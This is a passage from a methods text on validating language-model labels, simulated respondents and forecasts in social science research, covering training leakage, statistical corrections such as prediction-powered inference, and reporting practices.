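The simulated averages were within 0.10 of the real ones, on a scale from 0 to 1, for 14 of the 22 questions. Some of the others were far off. The simulated average for walking corresponded to a few times a week, while the real average was closer to a few times a month. In the simulation, 64% of residents had opened a window in the past day, compared with 37.5% of real residents.

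The researchers could partly have predicted where the simulation would fail. The most consistent finding in this literature is that simulated answers vary too little, and Bafna and colleagues had run a pilot on 2024 data in which ideology was also the only group comparison that failed. A researcher with past human answers to similar questions can run the same kind of pilot. But nothing in the simulated answers indicated that the simulation had failed on the questions about walking and windows.

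Expert judgement is a poor substitute for such a pilot. Peng and colleagues asked 68 people, mainly scholars and managers, to predict the effects in five experiments for human participants and for their simulated twins. The real effect fell within the 95% confidence interval of the experts' predictions in all five experiments for the human participants, but in only two for the twins.

### Training leakage

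Bafna and colleagues were so careful about timing because the result a model is supposed to predict may already be in its training data. This overlap between training data and test data is called training leakage, and it can make recall look like forecasting skill. Suppose half of the headlines in a test were in the training data along with the later share prices, and the model gets 90% of those right. On the other half it guesses and gets 50%. Its overall score is 70%, but it will be right on only 50% of tomorrow's headlines.

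Ludwig and colleagues tested for leakage using 10,000 Congressional bills introduced between 1973 and 2016. From the description alone, GPT-4o correctly predicted whether a bill would pass in 91.2% of cases for the House and 92.5% for the Senate. They attribute this accuracy to leakage. But only 7.4% of the bills passed the House and 6.0% passed the Senate, so always predicting failure would have been correct 92.6% and 94.0% of the time. GPT-4o did slightly worse, so its accuracy is not evidence that it either foresaw or remembered the outcomes. A more informative measure would be how many bills GPT-4o correctly identified among the roughly 740 that passed the House.

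A second test provides better evidence. The researchers gave GPT-4o the first half of each description and asked for the rest, and it completed 344 of them word for word. A well-informed person could guess some endings, such as that a bill about the boundary of Crater Lake concerns a national park in Oregon, but 344 exact matches are much harder to explain by guessing alone. Exact matches understate the problem, since a text in the training data can improve a model's answers even if the model can't reproduce it. However, the matches don't show that GPT-4o had memorized how the votes went.

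Telling the model to ignore later information didn't stop the leakage. GPT-4o still completed 330 descriptions exactly when told to disregard anything after the bill's introduction. In a similar test on 10,000 financial headlines from 2019, exact completions rose from 60 to 73 when the prompt included a date limit. This is probably because a model's knowledge isn't labeled by date, so the model can't set aside what came later.

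Ludwig and colleagues also cite a clear case of leakage. Sarkar and Vafa asked Llama 2 to predict companies' risks from earnings calls held between September and November 2019, and more than a quarter of its answers mentioned Covid-19.

### Designs that prevent leakage

For each text, Ludwig and colleagues compare two probabilities. One, q(t), is the probability of the text's actual training status t, meaning whether it was in the training data or not. The other, q(t | D), is the same probability once we know that the researcher chose the text for the test. A test score is free of leakage bias if

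q(t | D) / q(t) − 1

is zero for every text, or at least unrelated to how well the model does on it. In other words, knowing that a text is in the test should tell us nothing useful about whether the model has read it. Researchers can achieve this in several ways.

Researchers can ensure that a model hasn't read the test documents by downloading one with published weights and testing it only on documents that appeared after the weights were published. This method excludes the leading closed models, whose developers keep the training data secret and may continue training them. Relying on a model's stated training cutoff date is less reliable, because researchers have questioned whether such dates are accurate.

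A model is unlikely to have read confidential case notes that never left a court's files, so a researcher could use the model to test whether the notes predict pretrial release. This reasoning fails for later tests if the researcher sends the notes to a company that trains on users' data.

**Random sampling from a known corpus.** Suppose a researcher has every economics paper from 2000 to 2020 and uses a random sample of them to test whether a model can predict citations from abstracts. The sample is drawn independently of the developer's training data, so the model's score is a fair estimate of its score on the whole corpus. But if the model has memorised half of the corpus, it has also memorised about half of the sample, and the score doesn't show how well the model would predict citations for papers from 2027. This design is therefore useful for describing a fixed collection but not for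 forecasting.

Researchers can register predictions before the outcomes exist, as Bafna and colleagues did. This method works even with closed models, but researchers have to wait for the results.

### Forecasts of unpublished experiments

Leakage can inflate a model's measured forecasting accuracy. *The AI interviewer* mentions a study by Chen and colleagues that reports about 78% accuracy in predicting the outcomes of 276 field experiments in economics. If the model was trained on the papers reporting those experiments, part of that accuracy comes from recall rather than prediction.

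The economist Eva Vivalt took more care in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026). She gave models the registered plans of experiments, without web access, and scored their forecasts against results that first became public after each model's stated cutoff. The main sample has 1,459 questions from 36 papers. She also had the models flag any result they recalled. They flagged none in the papers she kept but some in papers she had excluded because of earlier publicity, which suggests that the flag works at least some of the time.

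The newest model, GPT-6 Astra, had the smallest sample, with 862 forecasts from 21 papers. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations, but most effects in economics are small, so comparing it with simple rules is more informative. Astra's mean squared error was 0.021, compared with 0.040 for always predicting no effect and 0.035 for predicting the average effect in the other papers. GPT-5.1's was 0.030 on the same papers. Both models clearly beat the simple rules, unlike GPT-4o on the bills, where always answering "fails" did better.

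The design still relies on the companies' stated cutoffs, and 21 papers is a small sample, especially since a handful of them account for much of the error. Vivalt dropped each paper in turn and also removed the most accurately forecast ones to check whether a few leaked results could explain the accuracy. Human experts didn't forecast the same questions, so the study can't show whether the models would beat them.

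The models also gave each forecast a range meant to contain the result 80% of the time, and about 80% of the results fell within it. Forecasts with wider ranges tended to have larger errors. Users would therefore have had some warning of which forecasts to distrust, which they didn't get from the simulated residents of Baltimore.

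## Statistical correction with a checked sample

A researcher can correct a finding for a model's errors without knowing which texts the model mislabelled or why. The correction requires only the model's average error in each group, which the researcher can estimate from a random sample of checked texts, just as a pollster can estimate a party's support without knowing how each citizen will vote.

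The researcher compares the model's labels with reference labels, which come from a procedure the researcher trusts, usually careful reading by trained people. A random part of the collection that has both is called a validation sample. When the label is the outcome in a regression, the procedure that Ludwig and colleagues describe has four steps:

1. The model labels every text.
2. The researcher draws a random sample of the texts and gives each one a reference label.
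3. For each sampled text, the researcher computes the error Δ = V̂ − V, the model's label minus the reference label, and regresses it on the explanatory variable W. The coefficient λ̂ estimates how the errors vary with W.
4. The researcher regresses the model's labels on W in the remaining texts, which gives the plug-in estimate β̂ (the result one gets by treating model labels as correct), and subtracts λ̂ from it:

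β̂(corrected) = β̂ − λ̂.

Ludwig and colleagues print a plus sign in this formula, although they describe the correction as a subtraction in the text. The minus sign is right when error is defined as V̂ − V, because the plug-in estimate then equals the true coefficient plus λ. Adding λ would double the bias instead of removing it. A plus sign would be correct if error were defined as V − V̂, as it is later in their paper.

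When the label is an explanatory variable, as in the audit of share returns and headlines, the researcher needs a different formula but the same kind of sample.

### Removing the false gap

In the earlier example, 30% of the reports in each of two newspapers mention a legal risk, but the model's labels show a gap of 7 percentage points because it wrongly flags more of B's harmless reports. Suppose the researcher now reads 200 random reports from each paper. On average, the results would be:

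| | Newspaper A | Newspaper B |
|---|---|---|
| Rate the model reports | 30.5% | 37.5% |
| Wrongly flagged, of 200 checked | 7 | 21 |
| Missed, of 200 checked | 6 | 6 |
| Average error | (7 − 6) / 200 = 0.5 points | (21 − 6) / 200 = 7.5 points |
| Corrected rate | 30% | 30% |

The false gap disappears on average, but in any one study the counts will differ by chance. If the model has labelled a very large number of reports, nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the 400 checked ones. Each error is +1, −1 or 0, so the variance of the errors is the share of wrong labels minus the square of the average error. (*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives an equivalent formula in terms of the model's error rates.)

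A: 0.065 − 0.005² = 0.0650

B: 0.135 − 0.075² = 0.1294

Standard error of the corrected gap = √(0.0650/200 + 0.1294/200) = 0.031

The corrected gap therefore has a standard error of about 3.1 points. If a researcher ignored the model and compared only the 400 reference labels, the variance would be 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 in each paper, and the standard error would be √(0.21/200 + 0.21/200) = 0.046, or 4.6 points. Reaching 3.1 points by hand labelling alone would take about 430 reports from each paper instead of 200. With 5,000 model-labelled reports per paper, as in the original example, the corrected standard error rises slightly to 3.3 points.

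The uncorrected gap had a standard error of less than one point, but that measured only how precisely the researcher had estimated the wrong number. The result looks much less certain after the correction because its standard error is larger.

Subtraction also restores real differences that evenly spread errors have shrunk. In the earlier example, where a 10-point gap shrank to 8, the model's average error is 2 points lower in the group with the higher rate, so subtracting each group's average error restores the 10-point gap.

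A researcher can use the same arithmetic to plan how many texts to check. Detecting a real effect four times in five, at the usual 5% significance level, requires a standard error of about the effect divided by 2.8. For a gap of 10 points, the standard error must be about 3.6 points, which would take roughly 150 checked reports per paper with the model's help and 330 without it. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides software and general formulas for this. The formulas reduce to the classical ones when the model's labels are uninformative. Researchers who plan as if model labels were reference labels will check too few texts.

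### Prediction-powered inference

Survey statisticians have long used this kind of correction under the name "difference estimator". Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, extended it to many other quantities, including medians and the coefficients of linear and logistic regressions. They call the measured effect of the errors the rectifier. For an average, with n checked texts and N others, their estimate is

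θ̂ = (average V̂ in the N texts) − (average V̂ − V in the n texts),

with a 95% confidence interval of

θ̂ ± 1.96 √(σ²(V̂ − V)/n + σ²(V̂)/N),

where σ² is the variance of the quantity in brackets. The interval is valid in large samples however bad the model is, because bad labels increase the first variance and so widen the interval. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) describes this as a loss of efficiency but not of validity.

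The corrected interval can even be wider than one computed from the reference labels alone. When N is very large, the model helps only if its errors vary less than the reference labels do, and in rare categories even an accurate model's errors can vary more. Suppose 2% of reports mention a bribe, and the model misses 10% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. The model is 95% accurate, but the variance of its errors is 0.049, while the variance of the reference labels is 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0196. The corrected interval would be 58% wider than the one from the reference labels alone.

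*PPI++* (2023) reduces this problem by giving the model's labels a weight w:

θ̂ = (average V in the n texts) + w × (average V̂ in the N texts − average V̂ in the n texts).

With w = 0 the model's labels have no effect on the estimate, and with w = 1 the formula is the original one. The best weight depends on how closely the two sets of labels agree. If their correlation is ρ and N is very large, n reference labels combined with the model's labels at the best weight give as precise an estimate as n / (1 − ρ²) reference labels alone. In the bribery example ρ is 0.48, so the interval is 12% narrower than with the same reference labels alone.

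By the same formula, a weak model adds little. The digital twins described earlier had a correlation of 0.20 with the people they imitated, so adding an unlimited number of twins to a survey of 1,000 people would make its estimates only about as precise as those from a survey of 1,040. For the model whose essay scores had a correlation of 0.73 with human scores, adding unlimited model scores would be about as useful as doubling the number of human scores.

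*PPI++* describes the weighted method as "essentially never worse" than using reference labels alone. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, show that this holds only in large samples, because the researcher has to estimate the best weight from the few texts that have reference labels. For data that follow a bell curve, the method helps only if

|ρ| > 1/√(n − 2).

The correlation must therefore exceed 0.24 with 20 checked texts but only 0.07 with 200. Using the same texts to choose the weight and to compute the estimate also makes the intervals too narrow. In a test on protein data with 20 reference labels, the nominal 95% intervals contained the right answer only 87% of the time, even though the correlation was 0.81. Splitting the sample and choosing the weight for each half from the other half avoids this problem but raises the threshold somewhat (to 0.10 with 200 texts). These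 problems are serious with 20 checked texts but minor with several hundred.

### Design-based supervised learning

Naoki Egami and colleagues proposed a related method, design-based supervised learning, in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023). Basic prediction-powered inference uses the model's labels unchanged. Egami's method first uses the checked texts to learn to predict the correct label from the model's label and the explanatory variables. In the newspaper example, 89% of the reports that the model flags in A mention a legal risk, compared with 72% in B. The method would therefore replace a flag with about 0.89 in A and 0.72 in B.

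Call this improved prediction g. Let π be the probability that the researcher checks a given text, and let S be 1 if the researcher checked it and 0 otherwise. The method gives each text the value

Ṽ = g + (S/π)(V − g)

and runs the regression on these values. Suppose the researcher checks 200 of B's 5,000 reports, so π is 0.04, and consider a harmless report that the model flagged. If the researcher doesn't check it, its value is 0.72. If the researcher does, its value is 0.72 + 25 × (0 − 0.72) = −17.28. That looks absurd, but the average over many possible samples is 0.96 × 0.72 + 0.04 × (−17.28) = 0, which is the correct label. This works for any g, so a poor g costs precision but doesn't bias the result. To keep g from being tested on the texts it learned from, the researcher splits the data into parts and predicts each part using the others. In the newspaper example, a well-estimated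 g would lower the standard error of the gap from 3.1 to about 2.9 points.

The probability π can differ between texts as long as the researcher knows it and it is never zero. Varying it is useful for rare categories. In the bribery example, a random sample of 200 reports would contain about 4 that mention a bribe. If the researcher instead checked 100 flagged and 100 unflagged reports, the sample would contain about 27, and the standard error of the estimated rate would fall from 0.99 points to 0.52. But the 100 unflagged reports would usually include no missed bribes, so the researcher would still know little about how many the model misses.

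### What the correction requires

Both methods depend on random selection. Texts that a coder happened to read first or found interesting may have different errors from the rest. The sample must also cover every group in the comparison. If the researcher checked only newspaper A and applied its correction of 0.5 points to both papers, the false gap would still be 7 points.

The model's labels for the sample must come from the same process as its labels for everything else. Because companies sometimes change their models without notice, errors measured in March may not match those in labels produced in June. The simplest precaution is to have the model label the whole collection first and draw the sample afterwards. If the model changes partway through, the sample will include labels from both versions in roughly the right proportions.

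*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* advises keeping the reference labels out of the prompt and any training. A prompt revised until it gets 200 texts right will probably do worse on the other 9,800, so the errors measured on those 200 would understate the bias. Ludwig and colleagues suggest using the validation sample both to choose the model and prompt with the smallest bias and to correct the result, but using separate texts for each step is safer.

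The hardest requirement to meet is correct reference labels, because the correction moves the estimate towards what the human readers would have found. Suppose these readers are also misled by courtroom metaphors and wrongly flag 5% of B's harmless reports but none of A's. The corrected labels would then show a false gap of 3.5 points, and checking more texts would make that gap look more certain. More than one reader should therefore label at least part of the sample. If careful readers disagree about what counts as populism, for example, a statistical correction can't define it for them.

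### How much it helps in practice

Ludwig and colleagues tested the correction by repeating their simulation with the Congressional bills. This time they used the human labels for 250 of the 5,000 bills in each draw to correct the estimate. They did this 1,000 times for each combination of topic, explanatory variable, model and prompt. The corrected estimates were close to unbiased, and their 95% intervals contained the right answer about 95% of the time. In every combination, they were also more accurate on average than estimates from the 250 human labels alone. Results were similar with 125 labels.

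Other tests are less favourable. In *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates*, Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues (2025) compared the two methods on four datasets, with labels from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and three other models. On average, both methods beat expert labels alone, and design-based supervised learning did best. But on a misinformation dataset, the latter did worse than expert labels alone at every sample size, and the researchers couldn't find out why. The methods became unstable with fewer than 200 expert labels.

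In *Beyond Hard Labels*, Wang and Li (2026) tested newer models on three datasets. They also tried replacing each label with the model's probabilities for the categories, so that a doubtful case counted for less than a clear one. The table shows the typical error (root mean square, in percentage points) of the regression coefficients with Claude Sonnet 5. They had 300 human labels for hate speech comments and 450 for protest events.

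| | Hate speech, labels | Hate speech, probabilities | Protest events, labels | Protest events, probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 5.51 | 5.16 | 3.47 | 3.46 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 5.67 | 4.84 | 5.34 | 4.38 |
| Design-based supervised learning | 4.81 | 4.66 | 4.26 | 4.09 |
| Human labels alone | 5.23 | 5.23 | 5.19 | 5.19 |

With ordinary labels, the simple version of prediction-powered inference did worse than human labels alone for all three models on these datasets. Design-based supervised learning did better than human labels alone for all three models and all three datasets, lowering the typical error by 7% to 18%. This is a useful gain, equivalent to about 15% to 50% more human labels, but much smaller than one might expect given how cheap model labels are. Asking the models for probabilities improved the corrected estimates in every case and costs very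 little.

For protest events, the uncorrected estimates were the most accurate, evidently because the model's bias was smaller than the noise the correction added. If the false gap between the newspapers had been 2 points instead of 7, correcting it with 200 texts per paper would also have increased the typical error. This is a poor reason to skip the correction, because without a validation sample the researcher can't know whether the bias is 2 points or 7, and the uncorrected interval doesn't account for the bias. The noise also shrinks as the researcher checks more texts, while the bias stays the same.

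Baumann and colleagues give the strongest evidence against expecting much from model labels. They found that 1,000 human labels alone led to fewer wrong conclusions on average than any method that used model labels. They also tested the common shortcut of using human labels where they exist and model labels everywhere else, and the false positive rate stayed at 30% or more. In the newspaper example, replacing 200 of each paper's 5,000 model labels with human ones would only reduce the false gap from 7 points to 6.7.

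One proper correction held false positives to the intended 5% with only 100 human labels. It mostly checked texts that the model seemed likely to have mislabelled, then adjusted for the texts' unequal chances of being checked. But the corrected analyses missed real effects far more often than the shortcut did, by up to 60 percentage points. Some of that loss is unavoidable, because an interval that reflects the real uncertainty is wider. With 50 checked reports from each newspaper, the corrected gap would have a standard error of 6.2 points, and the researcher would reliably detect only gaps of about 17 points or more.

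The tests' results differ partly because they used different collections. Many of Baumann and colleagues' datasets had only a few thousand texts, so once 1,000 had human labels, the model's labels could add little. Their models were also older than Wang and Li's. Desai and colleagues conclude from the literature that the gains "tend to be small" and that nobody can guarantee them in a particular case. That seems fair for studies with a few hundred checked texts and concepts that models label poorly. The gains should be larger when the collection is huge and the model's labels closely match those of trained readers.

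### Less to gain from searching

Correction also gives researchers less reason to try prompts until one produces the desired result. Ludwig and colleagues point out that all corrected estimates are of the same quantity, defined by the reference labels, whichever model or prompt the researcher uses.

In the earlier example, switching between two prompts moves the gap between two groups by 6 points, because the prompts disagree on 6% of the texts in one group and none in the other. Without correction, labelling more texts doesn't reduce this shift. With 200 checked texts per group, switching prompts moves the corrected gap only by chance, typically by √(0.06 × 0.94 / 200) = 0.017, or 1.7 points. The change is equally likely to go in either direction, whichever one the researcher wants. With 800 checked texts per group, the typical change falls to 0.8 points.

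A researcher who tried a hundred prompts could still pick the most favorable corrected result, so it is still worth settling on a prompt before looking at the finding. A researcher could also cheat by redrawing the validation sample until the result changed, but this would be slow because each new sample means reading hundreds more texts.

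## Current validation practice and what it should require

All of these corrections require a validation sample, and without one a researcher can't say how often the model was wrong. Desai and colleagues examined whether and how researchers publishing in leading journals check a model's output.

### What published studies report

A search of eight journals, including PNAS, Nature Human Behaviour and the American Political Science Review, covered 2,143 papers published between 2022 and September 2025. In 27 of them, researchers had prompted a language model to measure a social concept, such as sentiment or ideology. These papers contained 50 measurement tasks, and in 47 of those tasks the model labelled texts or other data.

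| What the researchers reported | Tasks, out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Which model they used | 48 |
| The prompt | 45 |
| Any validation | 42 |
| Settings such as temperature | 26 |
| How they handled refusals and other unusable answers | 21 |
| More than one kind of validation | 14 |
| How they turned the model's text into a label or number | 6 |

Five of the eight tasks with no reported validation supplied measurements for a paper's main study. In one paper, a model labelled headlines for four concepts, and the researchers validated only the labels for the concept most central to their question. They evidently knew how to validate labels, so Desai and colleagues suspect that some of these gaps reflect priorities more than a lack of methods.

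Most researchers who validated the model's output compared it with an accepted measurement of the same concept (39 tasks according to the paper's text, 38 according to its figure). The quality of these comparisons varied. For eight tasks, the researchers used labels from a ready-made program such as LIWC, which counts words from fixed lists, and for six of those they didn't check whether the program worked on their texts. One study had human labels for only 50 of its 68,000 posts.

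Many researchers also reported plain percentage agreement, which can look good by chance. Suppose 2% of reports mention a bribe, as in the earlier example, and a model answers "no" every time. It agrees with a perfect reader on 98% of the reports and finds no bribes at all. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement one would expect by chance, given how often each side uses each label. Here both are 0.98, so κ is 0.

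Twenty-seven papers are too few to estimate how common each practice is, and the researchers may have run checks they didn't report. Most of the work predates the 2026 guidelines. But the journals are among the most selective in their fields, and later researchers are likely to copy what they publish.

Methodological papers often neglect validation too. Baumann and colleagues screened 1,592 papers and reviewed the 93 that tested language models as annotators or advised social scientists on using them. Eighty-five recommended using models, at least under some conditions, and 48 of those 85 disregarded validation. Only four papers mentioned that labelling errors could lead to false conclusions in a later statistical analysis. The review covered papers that applied researchers would probably consult for advice, but not ordinary applied studies, so it can't show how often those studies skip validation.

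### Six kinds of validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a measurement captures the concept it is meant to measure. Desai and colleagues divide the evidence for it into six kinds. They illustrate these with a study in which a model labels survey answers by how safe people feel in their neighbourhood.

| Kind | Question | Check in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the labels look plausible? | See whether the overall distribution of labels is believable |
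| Convergent | Do they match an accepted measurement of the same concept? | Compare them with the researchers' own labels for a representative sample |
| Content | Do they cover every part of the concept? | See whether the labels reflect traffic as well as crime, if the definition includes both |
| Discriminant | Do they measure a related concept instead? | Try answers that are negative about the neighbourhood but don't mention safety |
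| Predictive | Do they go along with outside quantities that they should be related to? | Compare them with the presence of working street lamps |
| Hypothesis | Do they support what theory predicts? | See whether they are related to neighbourhood cohesion as expected |

Convergent validity is the most common check in current practice, and it is the right place to start for most studies because the reference labels it uses can also correct the finding. Face validity is a much weaker check. In the example of the two newspapers, a rate of 37.5% would not have looked odd.

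Hypothesis validity is a useful check when it concerns a relation that the study is not testing and that other evidence has already established. A researcher who keeps a prompt because its labels support the theory under test is searching for the answer they want, even if they call it validation.

### When agreement with human labels isn't enough

Pita (2026) argues in *Correct Codes for the Wrong Reasons?* that agreement with human coders makes a model reliable but doesn't make its labels valid. The model may be responding to some feature of the text that usually accompanies the concept being coded, and the human coders may be doing the same.

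Pita's best example is a study by Matz and colleagues, in which ChatGPT and human raters rated romantic attraction from transcripts of speed dates. The researchers knew whether each pair had exchanged contact details afterwards. ChatGPT's ratings correlated with the human ratings at 0.21 to 0.35, but both correlated with the exchange of contact details at only about 0.12. Both treated negation as a sign of rejection, although in these conversations it weakly predicted attraction. Without the outcome data, a researcher might have taken the agreement as evidence that both were right. This is a single study, though, and few researchers would consider a correlation of 0.35 good agreement.

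Another of Pita's examples supports a different conclusion, that researchers should compare a model's codes with human codes separately for each group. Ashwin and colleagues had four models code 2,407 interviews with Rohingya refugees and their Bangladeshi hosts. For ten of the 19 codes, the models' errors varied with the characteristics of the people interviewed, and for low educational ambition the errors were large enough to reverse the sign of a relationship. A conventional statistical model trained on the human codes had biased errors on only one code. The best language model agreed poorly with the human coders (F1 = 0.41), and the researchers found the bias by comparing its codes with the human codes.

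If the reference labels capture the concept and the validation sample is random, the statistical correction works for that collection even when the model relies on a shortcut, such as a feature that usually accompanies the concept. The shortcut matters if the human readers rely on it too, or if the researcher uses the same model and prompt on other texts, where the feature may no longer accompany the concept.

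Pita proposes splitting a concept into parts. In moral foundations theory, for example, a text expresses "care" if it presents a being as suffering, treats the suffering as morally relevant, takes a stance towards it, and isn't really about fairness, loyalty or authority. The model judges each part separately and quotes the passage that supports its judgement, and a written rule combines the results. When a label is wrong, the researcher can see which part caused the error. This seems useful for complicated concepts, but a model can take a shortcut on each part too, and the quoted passage may not be what led to its judgement. Someone still has to check the model's judgements on each part against human readings.

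### What a study should do

The failures described so far suggest a fairly short list of requirements, most of which take little extra work once a researcher has decided to read some of the texts.

A study should start with a written definition of what counts as an instance of the concept and what doesn't. Without one, a model may apply a different definition from the annotators', as the leading models of 2026 possibly did with empathy. Yet for 29 of the 50 tasks that Desai and colleagues examined, the researchers gave only a word or short phrase, as in a prompt that asked whether a post was offensive. Only four tasks had prompts with detailed criteria. Desai and colleagues cite work by Halterman and Keith in which detailed definitions sometimes made a model's labels worse, so a researcher should test whether to include the definition in the prompt. Even if the prompt omits it, the people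 who make the reference labels need it. They should apply it separately to the same texts, compare results, and rewrite it where they disagree.

The validation sample has to come from the researcher's own collection, because a model that succeeds with speeches may fail with manifestos. *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research* (Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues, 2026), a task-force report for the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), therefore recommends a new test set for every new application. It gives the example of a model that translated questionnaires into Spanish and Chinese reasonably well but did much worse in another language. The validation sample should also be random, or at least drawn with known probabilities.

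*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* recommends deciding in advance how much agreement the analysis requires, so that a researcher doesn't simply accept whatever score the model reaches. It also recommends balancing the sample across categories, which helps with rare categories but can mislead anyone who treats the sample as random. For example, a model might miss 10% of bribery reports and wrongly flag 5% of the others. In a balanced sample of 100 reports of each kind, it flags 90 correctly and 5 wrongly, so 95% of its flags are right. In the full collection, where only 2% of reports mention a bribe, 27% of its flags are right. The researcher has to weight the sample to match the real proportions.

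Overall accuracy didn't reveal the false gap between the two newspapers, so researchers should report errors for each group they compare and list false positives and misses separately. If the study compares refugees with hosts, the sample needs enough of both.

Researchers should also try several reasonable prompts, chosen before they see the finding, and report the result under each. In the audit of financial headlines, changing the model or prompt could reverse the sign of a coefficient. Pita describes a similar reversal in labelling. A model marked appeals to authority 96% more often than people did, then 38% less often after researchers added worked examples to the prompt. Relabelling part of the collection with the same prompt takes little extra work and exposes labels that change by chance.

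The paper should name the exact version of the model, the dates of use, the settings and how the researcher accessed it. "ChatGPT" isn't enough, because the name covers many models. Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues explain in *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science* that even one version can behave differently through a website than through a programming interface, since the website may add instructions that the user can't see. They also point out that some leading models no longer let users set the temperature.

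Researchers should report refusals separately in their results. In the papers that Desai and colleagues reviewed, one team discarded texts that had triggered a content filter, and another asked the model again until it gave a number. Either practice can bias a finding. Suppose 20% of the posts on each of two platforms are hateful. The filter blocks 10% of the hateful posts on the first platform and 50% on the second, where people write more explicitly, and it blocks nothing else. If the researcher drops the blocked posts, the rates become 18/98 = 18.4% and 10/90 = 11.1%. The platforms seem to differ by 7 points, although every label the model gave was correct. A researcher can avoid this by reading the refused texts, or a random sample if there are too many.

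Finally, researchers have to check again after any change to the model, the prompt or the kind of text. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, succeeded on the car wash question but failed when the prompt was longer. Rothschild and colleagues recommend monitoring a system for as long as it is in use. Benoit, De Marchi and colleagues (2026) set a good precedent in *Using large language models to analyze political texts through natural language* by repeating their measurements three months later, and again with open-weight models.

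### How much a clean sample proves

A reader who finds no errors in 50 texts may feel reassured. But if the model mislabels a share p of the collection, the chance that n random texts contain no errors is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest error rate that the clean sample leaves plausible:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

| Texts checked, no errors found | Error rate could still be as high as | Chance that a category with 2% of texts is missing from the sample |
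|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 36% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 13% |
| 200 | 1.5% | 2% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | almost 0 |

For a collection of 68,000 posts, an error rate of 5.8% would mean almost 4,000 wrong labels. If a category makes up 2% of the collection, a random sample of 50 posts has a better than one-in-three chance of containing no examples of it, and the check then can't show whether the model ever recognises that category.

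The error rate is even more uncertain when the sample contains errors. If 5 of the 50 labels are wrong, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate runs from about 3% to 22%. Splitting the sample between groups also adds uncertainty. With 25 texts from each of two groups and no errors, the error rate in either group could still be 11%.

Whether this is good enough depends on the size of the effect. If a check of 50 texts from each group finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 5.8% in one group and zero in the other, which could create a gap of nearly 6 points. That would matter little for a measured gap of 20 points, but it could account for all of a 3-point gap. Papers should therefore report the interval around the error rate and compare it with the size of the effect.

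### Labels, simulated respondents and forecasts

These requirements fit text labelling best, because a trusted reader can check the labels against the text. Simulated respondents' answers have no source text to check, so the only adequate comparison is with real people from the population under study who answer the same questions. Ludwig and colleagues treat simulation as a measurement problem like labelling, and conclude that simulated answers can amplify a small sample of human answers but can't fully replace it.

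The human answers should preferably be new, so that the model can't have seen them in training. Rothschild and colleagues also suggest looking for answers that don't exist on the questionnaire, implausible combinations of answers and unusually frequent refusals. Researchers can use these checks to reject a bad simulation, but plausible answers may still be wrong. The comparison with human answers has to cover whatever statistic the study will use. For example, matching averages are poor evidence that a simulation is suitable for studying disagreement.

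Forecasts are easier to validate in one respect, because the outcome eventually shows whether the model was right and nobody has to agree on a label. But researchers have to prevent leakage with one of the designs described earlier. They should also report how well a simple rule would have done, since GPT-4o's forecasts for the Congressional bills looked accurate but did worse than predicting that every bill would fail. Ludwig and colleagues also require researchers to prevent leakage when a model suggests hypotheses, because a hypothesis that looks new may repeat a study's result from the training data.

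### When the model may be better than its checkers

Everything above assumes that the reference labels are better than the model's. *AI and Research Methods* (2026), a survey of how political scientists use language models, argues that human labels become a less secure standard as models match or exceed human coders.

A simple calculation shows the problem. Suppose a model labels 98% of texts correctly and a human reader 95%, the labels are yes or no, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

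0.98 × 0.95 + 0.02 × 0.05 = 93.2%.

The model therefore seems to be 93.2% accurate, even though it is more accurate than the reader. A perfect model would score 95%, while one that copied all of the reader's mistakes would score 100%, so once a model is this good, higher agreement with the reader can mean worse labels.

The disagreements are worth examining. In this example they make up 6.8% of the texts, and the model is right in 72% of those cases (0.98 × 0.05 / 0.068). In a validation sample of 400 texts, a third, more careful reader would have about 27 to settle. That reader shouldn't know which label came from the model, and should also check some texts on which the first two labels agree, because both may be wrong.

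Whether a model can be better than people, and in what sense, depends on the concept. Whether a report mentions a lawsuit is a fact that a tired reader can miss, so a model could be more accurate. But if "offensive" means offensive to most readers, their reactions define the right answer, and a model that departs from them is wrong. Populism falls between these cases. A model may apply a definition of it more consistently than any expert, but it can't settle which definition is correct.

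For some questions, other tests can replace the human checker:

- A computer can check a formal proof, as with the Riemann hypothesis. People then need to confirm only that the formal statement matches the conjecture, which is far easier than following 17 million lines of code.
- If a model predicts that a compound will block an enzyme, a laboratory can test the compound, whether or not any chemist understands the prediction.
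- Later outcomes can settle forecasts and some judgements. In the speed-dating study, the exchange of contact details revealed an error that people and model shared.

Social scientists often have no proof, experiment or later event that would settle whether a label is correct, such as a label for the tone of a speech. They can still test the other kinds of validity, for example by checking whether the model labels harsh criticism as populism. They can also show how the finding changes under rival definitions. This evidence is weaker than a good set of reference labels, so the paper should make weaker claims.

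Using another model as the judge doesn't solve the problem. Rothschild and colleagues warn against relying on a model judge alone, partly because models tend to prefer text that models have written. Models can also share a bias, as three of them did when labelling tweets about abortion. *A Methodological Guide* accepts a compromise in which a strong and preferably different model drafts the reference labels and people verify them. This saves time, but people who see a confident answer first may accept it, as human checkers often did in the 2024 study in Nature. Having people label part of the sample before they see the draft would show whether this is happening.

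### Guidelines and journal rules

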